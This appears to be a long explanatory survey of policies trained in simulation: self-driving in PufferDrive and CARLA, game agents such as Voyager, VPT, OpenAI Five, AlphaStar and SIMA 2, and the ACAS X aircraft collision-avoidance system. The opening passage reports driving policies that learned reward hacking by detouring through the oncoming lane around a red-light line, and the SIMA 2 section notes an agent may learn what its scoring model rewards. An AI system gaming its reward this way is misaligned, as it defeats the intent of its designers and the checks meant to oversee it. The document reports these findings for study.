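In PufferDrive, a red light is a coloured line across the road, and a car that touches the line loses points. The line covers only the lane that enters the junction. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive around the line and go through the junction on red without a penalty.

The rewards favored this detour. With the weights that Sisask and colleagues used for testing, the penalty was 1 point for crossing a red line and about 0.25 points a second for driving against the direction of a lane, assuming the simulator measured direction against the lane the car was in. A two-second detour through the oncoming lane therefore lost half as many points as crossing the line. The group calls this reward hacking. It is also a simulator exploit, since no real traffic law lets a driver avoid a red light this way, and it came from a single simple rule,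 as sliding along walls did.

Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations by the Transformer and attributed only about 16% to the exploit. In the rest, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. CARLA counts this as an offence if the car is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. The training simulator does not, so the policy was tested on a different rule from the one it had learned.

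Gigaflow's policy committed very few red-light offences, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its lights and penalties worked in much the same way. They do not explain why the results differed. More training may have helped, but it can also lead a policy to discover an exploit, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek.

### Stop signs without a reward

Give-way signs are much more common than stop signs in Tartu, and the city map marks both with the same kind of line. The group wanted cars to stop at give-way signs only when another vehicle had priority. They found no general way to compute whether a car had given way, so they did not reward it and hoped the collision penalty would be enough.

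Of 117 stop-sign violations reviewed in the CARLA simulator, 62% occurred when there was no other vehicle that the car needed to consider. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

A further test showed that the cars probably ignored the stop lines. The group set up 63 junctions and roundabouts where two cars would collide if neither slowed down, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the group hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 cases. The cars, all driven by copies of the same policy, had learned their own way to avoid each other, which could fail badly with a human driver who expects priority.

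The policy was also inconsistent at pedestrian crossings. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of tests. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the policy stopped in 14% of tests, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so a car could pass just behind them without the risk that one would hesitate or turn back.

### Which faults come from missing physics

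| Failure | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Taking bends at impossible speeds | Physics: unlimited grip | Friction limit, already added |
| Steering too much or too little in CARLA | Physics: every car responded alike | Varied responses, already added |
| Driving round a red light | Rule: the line covers one lane | Penalise driving through the junction on red |
| Being caught in the junction when the light changes | Rule: training and test define the offence differently | Use one definition |
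| Ignoring stop lines | Reward: nothing for giving way | Add a reward or learn from human drivers |
| Stopping in tight turns | Probably the choice of maps | Train on more kinds of turn |

More detailed physics would help only with the problems in the first two rows, where simple limits and random variation have already removed the worst effects. A simulator with a perfect tyre model would still have the same gap in how it represents red lights.

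### Adding cameras back

A real car has to find other road users with cameras and other sensors, because it has no list of their exact positions. Three projects from 2026 first train a driving policy on boxes and lines, then teach it to use images.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extends PufferDrive with a simple camera view. The resulting simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and people as plain blocks, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It produces about 50,000 views a second on one graphics processor, roughly a thousand times as many as a photorealistic simulator.

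Their training has three stages. A teacher policy first learns by self-play from exact positions, as in Gigaflow. A student policy then drives all the cars using only the block images, and learns from what the teacher would do wherever each car ends up. In a test with a small network, the student reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps this way than by trial and error. In the last stage, the group pairs real photographs with block images of the same scenes and retrains the part of the student that processes images until both versions of a scene produce the same internal description. The part that plans the route stays fixed. When the group let it change and also stopped matching the internal descriptions, the final score fell by half.

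Rowe and colleagues tested their policies mainly in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recorded images so that a car can take a new path through them. Their best self-play policy scored 38.5 out of 100. The same network scored 35.7 when it learned by imitating human drivers, and 38.1 when it also had extra training data on recovering from mistakes. In the most hostile scenes, the self-play policy scored 21.6, below the plain imitation policy's 32.5. The researchers found that the imitation policy drove fast enough to escape cars that tried to hit it, while the self-play policy gave way and got stuck. When the self-play policy did collide, its average speed was 2 metres per second, compared with 5.3 for the imitation policy.

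In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) skipped the block images. Their teacher drove 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. They then trained an image network for ten hours on 1.83 million real images, each paired with a list of the objects in the scene, so that the image led to the same action as the list. They report that the resulting camera policy matches or exceeds earlier camera-based systems on HUGSIM, though they had to adapt two parts of the score because their policy doesn't plan a path in advance. The camera policy also performed nearly as well as its teacher, so on this test, switching from exact positions to images seems to have reduced performance fairly little.

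*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, has the highest HUGSIM score of the systems described here, 46.6. Its teacher learned mostly among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The team also tried self-play but found little benefit on nuPlan, which they attributed to the benchmark's traffic following the same model. On NAVSIM, which scores short paths planned from real camera images, the camera policy scored 95.3 and the recorded human driver 94.8. The test covers only a few aspects of driving over a short time, so the higher score doesn't show that the policy drives better than a person.

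Even the best of these scores are low for a vehicle that carries people. Rowe and colleagues' policy completed an average of 50% of its routes in HUGSIM, and 79% in the easy scenes. The gap between these results and the self-play figure of 3 million kilometres without an incident gives some idea of how much that figure depends on the environment in which it was measured.

### What the camera tests leave out

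A policy can't learn about anything else from a world of boxes, lines and traffic lights. Rowe and colleagues list debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting among the things Gigapixel cannot represent. The last stage of training uses real photographs, but it trains the student to match a block image of the same scene. If the photograph shows a mattress on the road and the block image doesn't, the student learns to treat the photograph as if the mattress weren't there.

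Hidden objects cause a different problem. Suppose a child stands behind a parked van. The teacher has the child's exact position and slows down, but the student sees only the van. In another scene, the same van hides nobody, and the teacher drives on. The student is therefore taught two different responses to identical views, and it may settle on a speed too high for the first scene and too low for the second. A careful human driver would slow down because someone might be there, but a teacher that always sees the child doesn't need to learn this. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the student may be unable to recover the teacher's information when something blocks the view.

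The Tartu group considers it realistic for a car that stays in one city to have a perfect map, but not to detect other road users perfectly. It plans to add hidden objects and detection errors to training. Training without such errors doesn't teach a policy to slow down when its sensors are unreliable.

There is still little evidence from real roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation and warn against making claims about the physical world until someone has tested the transfer. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for real traffic. The Xiaomi team mentions a real-world deployment, for which it trains the teacher with self-play, but its main results are all benchmark scores. A count of collisions and human interventions over many kilometres on public roads would be much stronger evidence.

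## Video games played through commands or through keyboard and mouse

An agent that learns to play Minecraft trains in the same game it will later play, so the game's strange physics doesn't cause a reality gap. A driving policy trained on boxes and lines does face that gap, because it eventually has to drive on real streets. Minecraft players, for example, can rise into the air by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under their feet, a normal and effective technique in the game that would be an exploit in a simulator meant for robots.

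Designers of game agents can leave out part of the interface. A person watches a screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, but an agent can instead read the game's internal data and give commands such as "mine three blocks of iron ore", which other software carries out. Such an agent may play well without being able to do much of what a human player does.

### One command for a thousand key presses

A Minecraft player gathers materials in a world of cubic blocks and uses them to make better and better tools. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamonds. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, report that skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. Their agent takes 20 actions a second, so 20 minutes is 24,000 actions.

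Like the robot that walks to the kitchen, an agent with a library of commands needs far fewer decisions to reach the reward at the end. It can call for logs, planks, sticks and a crafting table, then for a wooden pickaxe, stone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and so on up to the diamonds. If the plan takes 24 calls, each call replaces 1,000 actions.

Exploration also becomes much easier with a library, because "mine one log" is a single decision. Without one, cutting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even if the player is already facing the tree. A policy that attacks at random half the time would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts.

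### What the library did for Voyager

In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs that call Mineflayer, a library that controls a Minecraft character. GPT-4 first proposes a task that suits the character's situation, then writes a program for it. The game runs the program and returns any errors, along with messages such as "two more planks are needed". A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If not, the first copy revises the program, and after four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task. The agent saves programs that work so that later programs can call them.

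In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one, after 102 rounds. In three more runs without its collection of programs, it made iron tools but no diamond tool. Wang and colleagues also put it in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for four unfamiliar items, including a diamond pickaxe and a compass. It succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without its collection of programs, it succeeded in 11, including two of the three attempts at a diamond pickaxe, but needed more rounds on average. AutoGPT, another agent built on GPT-4, failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 when it could use Voyager's programs.

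The other agents used the same library, so these results are good evidence that Voyager's way of planning and saving programs works, although each test had only three runs. They provide little evidence of how hard Minecraft is for a machine, because the library automated so much of the play. To mine a block, it looked up the nearest blocks with the right name within 32 blocks, walked there, dug them out and collected them. The search did not check whether the character could see a block, so it could find ore inside solid rock. The library also made and smelted items without a menu, and fought animals and monsters. GPT-4 received the character's exact position, health and possessions as text.

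Voyager therefore could not mistake stone for ore, miss a target with the mouse or drag an item into the wrong slot. Its remaining failures were mostly mistakes about how the game works. It sometimes set itself the task of making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The judging copy of GPT-4 once failed to recognise spider string as proof that the character had beaten a spider.

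The interface also limited what Voyager could do in the game. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could not process images, so Voyager could not check the shape of anything it built. Its instructions were to avoid all tasks that involved building, placing or planting. It did build a house and a portal when people looked at the results and told it what to correct.

### Learning the keyboard from videos

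Baker, who had also led the hide-and-seek study, and his colleagues at OpenAI gave their Minecraft agent only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Many people post videos of themselves playing this way, but the videos do not record which keys they pressed. The group therefore paid players to record 1,962 hours of play together with every key press and mouse movement. They trained a network on these recordings to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do, because the later frames show the result. If a menu opens in the next frame, for example, the player has probably just pressed the key that opens it.

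The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with actions. A second network learned to predict each action from earlier frames alone, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors. The second network could then play, though not very well, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

The group trained it further on videos of the early game and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The reinforcement learning took about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or roughly 25 years of play. A penalty for straying too far from the policy learned from videos kept the agent from forgetting skills it did not yet need. An agent that started reinforcement learning without first training on videos received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

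The table gives the share of ten-minute episodes in which the final agent and skilled human players made or found each item.

| Item | VPT agent (%) | Human players (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | More than 80 | 57 |
| Diamond | Almost 20 | 15 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5 | 12 |

Baker and colleagues call this performance human-level for obtaining iron pickaxes and diamonds. However, the agent had practised this one sequence for 25 years of play and could not be given any other task, whereas Voyager could take on new tasks described in words.

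Diamonds are much easier to get with a command library. *Odyssey* (2024), which gave a language model a larger set of ready-made skills, reports a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of runs. The comparison with VPT is loose, because the two projects may have set up their worlds differently, but it suggests that most of the difficulty for VPT lay in seeing, moving and using menus. Simpler commands are not always enough, since Baker and colleagues report that earlier agents with a simplified set of actions found diamonds in only about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes. Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen, because they did not consider the comparison fair.

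A fairer test would keep the model fixed and change only the interface. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game agents, includes an illustrated example in which one model plays a Mario game once with keyboard and mouse and once with commands that have a meaning in the game. One example cannot show how large the difference usually is, but repeating the comparison across many games and runs could.

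Even a keyboard is an abstract interface by the standards of robotics. Holding one key makes the character walk, and the game controls the leg movements. This resembles the velocity commands that Truong and colleagues sent to Spot, except that the game carries out the command almost perfectly. The VPT agent had to learn where to walk and what to hit, but not how to keep its balance.

### Dota 2 without a screen

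Wins against human champions, unlike comparisons between programs, raise a question of fairness. A machine with better information or faster controls than the human players might win without better strategy.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 by two games to none in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, defend their own base and try to destroy the other team's. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per hero in that time, so its interface, unlike Voyager's library, did not reduce the number of decisions. However, OpenAI Five did not have to read the screen or use a mouse. At each decision, the policy received about 16,000 values describing the heroes, buildings and other units, and it returned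 a command such as an attack on a particular unit.

Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five on game data instead of screen images because they wanted to study strategy, and drawing the screen for every training game would have taken many times more computation. They withheld information that the game hides from human players. But the policy received everything visible at once, while a person has to move the view around the map and click on a unit to see some of its details. The researchers do not think this biased the comparison with human players much. They report that OpenAI Five was unusually good at judging when a badly wounded hero could safely attack. Practice may explain this, but exact figures for every visible hero's health must have helped.

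OpenAI Five's reaction time came from the way it exchanged data with the game. It observed every fourth frame, so an event could go unobserved for up to three frames. The game then ran for about four more frames while the policy computed its action. The total delay was five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, with an average of 217. People take about 250 milliseconds to react in simple laboratory tests and probably longer in a crowded game. OpenAI Five therefore had a small advantage in any one reaction, and it was never distracted.

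The human players also had to play a reduced version of the game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and some items that let a player control several units at once were banned. Hand-written rules determined which items its heroes bought, the order in which they improved their abilities, and how the team's courier delivered items. Human players have to make these decisions during the game, so part of the credit for a win belongs to the people who wrote the rules.

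The restrictions loosened during the project. In June 2018, both teams had to use the same heroes, no hero could become invisible, and there were several couriers instead of the usual one. On 18 August, the group switched to a single courier and removed some observations that it labelled "cheating" in its own records. A few days later, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the annual championship. It won all 12 listed games from October onwards, including the two against the champions. The late rule change may have contributed to the losses, but the later wins are stronger evidence because they came under rules closer to the normal game.

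After the match against the champions, anyone could play OpenAI Five online for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of the wins, the human team abandoned the game. Excluding those games, it still won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so it had few weaknesses that people could find and exploit in that time.

OpenAI Five showed that self-play can produce excellent tactics and teamwork in a restricted version of Dota 2. The agents received exact data about everything in view, so the result leaves open whether a machine could play at that level from the screen.

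Training took a lot of computing even without images. The main run lasted ten months and used 770 petaflop/s-days to update the network, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. These updates made up only about 30% of the cost. Much of the run also used versions of the game or the network that the group later changed. A new agent trained from the start in the final version needed 150 petaflop/s-days and beat the original in more than 98% of games.

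### StarCraft II and the speed of play

DeepMind's AlphaStar met similar objections in StarCraft II, where each player builds an economy and commands an army of units. In matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019, it beat two professional players, ten games to none in total. That version received a list of units and could see every visible part of the map without moving a camera. A newer version that had to move a camera lost a live game to one of the same professionals, but it had trained for less time, and a single game is weak evidence.

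Critics also objected to AlphaStar's speed. Its average number of actions per minute was no higher than a professional's, but an average doesn't show short bursts. A player who makes five actions every second makes 300 in a minute, and so does a player who does nothing for 50 seconds and then makes 30 a second for the next ten. Unlike any human, the second player can control every unit separately during a battle, when such control matters most.

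DeepMind then changed the interface so that the next version saw details only within a camera view and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, which limited bursts as well as the average rate. Playing online, it reached the Grandmaster league and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This result is better evidence of strategic skill than ten wins out of ten, though less spectacular. AlphaStar still did not read a screen, and it could select a unit without risking a misplaced click.

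Berner and colleagues note that the part of AlphaStar that estimated its chance of winning received information about the opponent's hidden units, while the policy did not. This does not make the matches unfair, because that part was used only in training and only the policy plays in the matches. Driving simulators use privileged information differently, since the student learns to copy the actions of a teacher that is given the position of every hidden pedestrian.

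### Football with buttons and football with joints

Two football environments differ in how much of the players' movement the interface handles. In Google Research Football, released in 2019, an agent chooses from 19 actions, including eight directions, three kinds of pass, a shot and a sprint, and the game carries out the running and kicking. In DeepMind's simulated humanoid football, published in 2022, an agent must control 56 joints. The agents first learned to imitate recorded human movements, then practised running, dribbling and shooting, and only then played two-against-two matches.

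To make a player run towards the ball for five seconds, a button-based agent can keep the same direction. A humanoid policy that sets 56 joint commands 30 times a second has to produce 8,400 numbers in that time, and a bad sequence makes the humanoid fall. This is why training a humanoid to play takes so much more computation, and why the humanoid matches had four players while the button-based game has 22.

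When agents play football by pressing buttons, researchers can study formations and passing in full teams from the start of training. In the game's usual single-player mode, however, the agent controls only one footballer at a time and the game's own rules move the teammates, so some of the apparent teamwork comes from the game's designers. The humanoids learned to coordinate without such rules, for example by moving into useful positions when a teammate had the ball, but only after they could move well enough for a pass to be worth waiting for.

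OpenAI Five handled the order of learning through its reward. Let p be the reward that a hero earns by its own actions and m the average over the team. The hero receives

(1 − t)·p + t·m,

where t is a number that the group calls team spirit. At t = 0, each hero learns only from its own successes, and at t = 1, all five share everything equally. The group started at 0.3, so that each hero could learn to fight without much noise from what its teammates did, and later raised t to 1.

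A policy trained in the button-based football game might help a robot decide when to pass, if it can already pass reliably. The humanoid experiment also suggests how a robot could learn the movements, though its simulated bodies were not models of particular machines. DeepMind later used related methods to train small humanoid robots to play one-on-one matches.

### Playing from the screen in 2026

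*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the most thoroughly documented recent agent that uses only a screen, keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of the language model Gemini, trained on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. It receives video frames and an instruction such as "craft a stone axe", and has no access to the game's internal data.

Despite its general knowledge, Gemini played poorly without training on games. A small model succeeded in 3.2% of tasks across ten games and research environments, and a larger one in 7.0%. SIMA 2, a Gemini model trained on games, succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players. The human players had to meet the same time limits, sometimes as short as three seconds, which lowered their scores. SIMA 2 remained weak at combat. Training on games also lowered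 the model's scores by 15% on a mathematics test and by about 20% on a science test, relative to the original Gemini.

SIMA 2's skills carried over only partly to other games. The SIMA Team tested it in Minecraft and in ASKA, a Viking survival game, neither of which it had trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor completed tasks in only two. Beginners also found many of the tasks hard. On their first attempts, people new to the games completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. SIMA 2 had an advantage in Minecraft because Gemini had learned from many texts and images about the game. ASKA is a better test of transfer because it came out only in 2024.

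SIMA 2 could also practise in ASKA without human examples. One Gemini model set tasks, another scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the results. At first it reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually passed all of them. The same scoring model supplied both the training signal and the final marks, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model rewards. A separate trial makes it less likely that this explains the whole gain. When people guided the agent through the early game, the version that had practised got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

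Other groups also report transfer between games. *NitroGen* (2026) extends VPT's approach to 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In unfamiliar games, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of models trained from scratch. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, warns that skill in one game and transfer to another are separate achievements. It describes a small model that learned from rule-based players in two or three browser games. On the first task of two unfamiliar games, the model succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the alternatives. These gains are clear, but success on a first task is limited evidence that a player understands a new game.

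Some recent agents still read the game's data. *Player-1* (2026) mentions one called Jev, which plays quickly from a structured description of the game without any images. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) introduces Buddy, which looks for problems in games under development. Buddy mainly uses internal game data but can also request screenshots. A studio can supply that data for its own unreleased game and does not have to train a special model. The paper considers Lumine the better choice for games with fast combat. Lumine plays with keyboard and mouse, has completed long stretches of *Genshin Impact*, and can transfer to new games.

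An agent that uses only a keyboard and mouse may still leave the low-level work to software. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), one agent entered four competitions on tasks in physical or three-dimensional settings. It used only keyboard and mouse, but for each competition the researchers wrote a separate program for it to operate. A button in such a program can do as much as a call to Voyager's library.

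The SIMA Team suggests that an agent like theirs might one day control a physical robot through a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 has so far acted only in virtual worlds, where the game turns every key press into a successful step. A real robot would need a low-level controller to turn key presses into steps on real floors, and the agent would have to learn what to do when a step fails.

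## An aircraft collision-avoidance policy computed on a coarse model

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) warns pilots of approaching traffic and, if necessary, instructs them to climb or descend. Unlike SIMA 2, it has moved from simulation to real aircraft, for which it is now an international standard. Its designers computed its advice on a model much simpler than SIMA 2's virtual worlds, with five variables to describe an encounter between two aircraft. They and several other groups then searched for failures using more detailed models and flight tests.

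### When to interrupt a pilot

A collision-avoidance system acts in roughly the last minute before a possible collision, if air traffic control has not kept two aircraft apart. Large airliners already carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. TCAS assumes both aircraft will continue in a straight line. If they would soon pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to respond, and chooses the direction that gives more separation. It then gives the mildest instruction that provides enough separation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from simulations that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond.

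*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) points out that pilots do not always behave as these rules assume. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. Their aircraft hit another whose crew was following a TCAS advisory to descend. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse the second crew's advisory.

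TCAS also alerts pilots when nothing is wrong. In more than four years of US recordings, 51% of its advisories (instructions to pilots) went to aircraft flying 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart vertically in visual conditions, which is a normal procedure. Pilots who receive many such alerts may stop trusting them. But alerting later leaves less time to avoid a collision, and changing one rule can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict.

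### Five variables and random accelerations

The designers of ACAS X expressed this trade-off as costs. A near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one. They then computed the advice with the lowest expected total cost in a Markov decision process. For vertical advice, its state consists of:

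- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the climb rate of the pilot's own aircraft
- the climb rate of the other aircraft
- the time until the two are too close horizontally
- the advisory currently in force

The abstraction map reduces all horizontal motion to one number, the time remaining until the aircraft meet. This does little harm if both aircraft fly straight, because climbing or descending hardly changes that time.

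The model also leaves out the reasons aircraft climb and descend. It has no controllers, flight plans or runways. Instead, the other aircraft's acceleration is random and averages zero, and the pilot takes a random time to respond to an advisory.

Random accelerations can represent gusts and small corrections, but they are a poor model of a pilot's decisions. If the accelerations have a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared and change every second, the change in vertical speed after three seconds has a standard deviation of about 5 feet per second. A pilot who begins a descent of 1,500 feet per minute changes vertical speed by 25 feet per second in about the same time. The model assigns a downward change that large a probability of less than one in a million. ACAS X can still respond once the descent has begun, because it updates its estimate of the situation and its advice every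 second.

### Computing the table backwards

The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts from the moment the aircraft would meet and works backwards. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 1. In some state late in the encounter, the chance of a near-collision is 20% without an advisory and 5% with an advisory to climb. The expected penalty is 200 for doing nothing and 1 + 50 = 51 for advising a climb, so the best action is to advise a climb.

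One step earlier, suppose the aircraft has a 1% chance of drifting into that state if the system does nothing, and all other outcomes are safe. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.51, while an advisory has a cost of at least 1, so the system should wait. Repeating this for every state and action produces a table of expected costs. Kochenderfer and colleagues report up to 10 million states. The calculation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and filled 300 megabytes.

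In flight, ACAS X uses its imperfect sensors to estimate how likely each state is, averages the costs in the table weighted by those probabilities, and gives the advice with the lowest cost. Costs outside the table discourage some advice, such as descending near the ground.

The optimised policy surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, it can delay an alert because one of them may soon drift above the other, and an early choice of direction could turn out wrong.

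### Fewer alerts, except beside parallel runways

In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.0480, compared with 0.0896 for TCAS. The risk ratio is the chance of a near-collision with the system divided by the chance without it, so the risk was about 46% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues give both 47% and 54% for this reduction, but the 54% is probably the ACAS X risk ratio divided by the TCAS one. They also report 40% fewer alerts overall with ACAS X. The table shows the number of advisories in three normal procedures.

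| Procedure | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Flying 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Approaching parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because its model did not include them. The designers had left them out because they are risky only when someone makes a mistake. An aircraft on the neighbouring approach is following a path to its own runway, but the model treats it like any other aircraft that might accelerate at random. Kochenderfer and colleagues thought a remedy might require more information from that aircraft. They found the problem by also testing ACAS X on simulated approaches that were not in the optimisation model.

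Later figures vary with the test. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that a newer version reduced near-collisions by 17% in a set of 75 million simulated encounters, by about 20% in a set of 6 million, and by 54% in a set of 100,000, where near-collisions were roughly 100 to 200 times as common as in the other two. In a further set, it cut alerts from 252,656 to 121,267.

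### Training an agent to cause near-collisions

The large simulations draw their encounters from statistical models of real traffic. Recent ones use nine months of radar tracks from much of the United States, and they restore turns, speeds and relations between variables, such as how aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. But random sampling finds rare failures slowly. If a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, a reliable estimate requires billions of encounters.

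Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures directly. The agent controls the random events in the simulator, such as a pilot's turns and climbs before an advisory. Over an encounter, it receives

Σ log p + E if there is a near-collision, or Σ log p − d if there is none.

Here p is the probability of each random event, E is a bonus and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance steers the search towards a near-collision, and the probabilities favour plausible behaviour. The agent needs no knowledge of how ACAS X works, because it only chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generator.

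Lee and colleagues applied this to a prototype of ACAS X. They found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The starting positions were already dangerous and the agent chose the events that followed, so these counts are not failure rates. Random sampling with the same computing time found no near-collisions between two aircraft. Most of the near-collisions involved very unusual flying, such as a sharp turn combined with a rapid descent.

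In a more important failure, three aircraft each received conflicting messages from the other two about whether to climb or descend. All three then received the same advice and gained no vertical separation. The model behind the table contains only two aircraft, so no test inside that model could have produced this failure. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

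The group also searched for encounters in which only one of the systems failed. They ran each search from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. In some of the 28, ACAS X had alerted too late, which is a drawback of avoiding unnecessary alerts.

The simulator used for these searches was also simplified, with noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed an advisory after a fixed delay. The search could find cases where a pilot manoeuvred the wrong way during the delay, but not cases where a pilot kept following a controller instead of the advisory, as happened over Überlingen.

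### When "do not climb" was the wrong advice

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used proof instead of sampling. They described the aircraft's motion with differential equations, so position and speed change continuously. An aircraft that follows an advisory first traces a parabola as it changes its climb rate, then a straight line. The group worked out which positions of the other aircraft are safe for each path and checked the result with a theorem-proving program.

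This gave them a formula that tests an advisory by simple arithmetic, without simulating the encounter, so they could check 648,591,384,375 combinations of values on the table's grid. They found potentially unsafe advice where a safer alternative existed in 2.4% of the combinations if the pilot responded immediately, and in 2.3% if the pilot responded after three seconds.

In one flagged case, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and the two are closing head-on at 180 feet per second. The pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the other is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they are more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. When they pass each other, about 22 seconds from the start, they are about 1,000 feet apart vertically.

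ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off after rising another 155 feet, while the other aircraft descends towards it. When they meet, they are 67 feet apart vertically and less than a foot apart horizontally. The advice would make sense if they were going to meet after 12 seconds, because levelling off would then keep them more than 400 feet apart.

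Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table. The table used a single number, the time remaining, in place of distance, speed and direction, and an error in that number reversed the effect of the advice. At the time of the paper, the developers were improving the system's timing estimates in response.

A flagged case is not always dangerous, because the analysis assumed that an advisory stays in force indefinitely, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. The analysis also assumed perfect sensors and no turns, so advice that passed the check could still fail if the other aircraft turned. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to follow-up advisories. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same safe regions as a test case for carrying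 a safety proof over from one version of a model to another.

### From prototype to standard

RTCA, the US body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that regulations require. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued instructions for manufacturers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version. ACAS X and TCAS will operate side by side for a long time.

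Other versions are for drones and helicopters. Katz and colleagues see a need for the helicopter version after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, although TCAS performed as intended. The version for large drones can also advise turns, so it needs a different abstraction map. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven variables for this version, including the distance, direction and speeds that the vertical model drops. The drone model, in turn, reduces all vertical motion to the time until the aircraft are too close in altitude.

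### What a million clean runs can show

The abstraction map may drop a variable that a failure depends on, such as whether a pilot obeys the controller instead of the collision-avoidance system. Two encounters that differ only in this variable are then identical in the simulator, with the same probability of every result, so no number of runs can show that only one of them is dangerous.

The usual statistics of testing do not account for this. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

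(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n (the rule of three). If one million runs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, but only for encounters as the simulator generates them.

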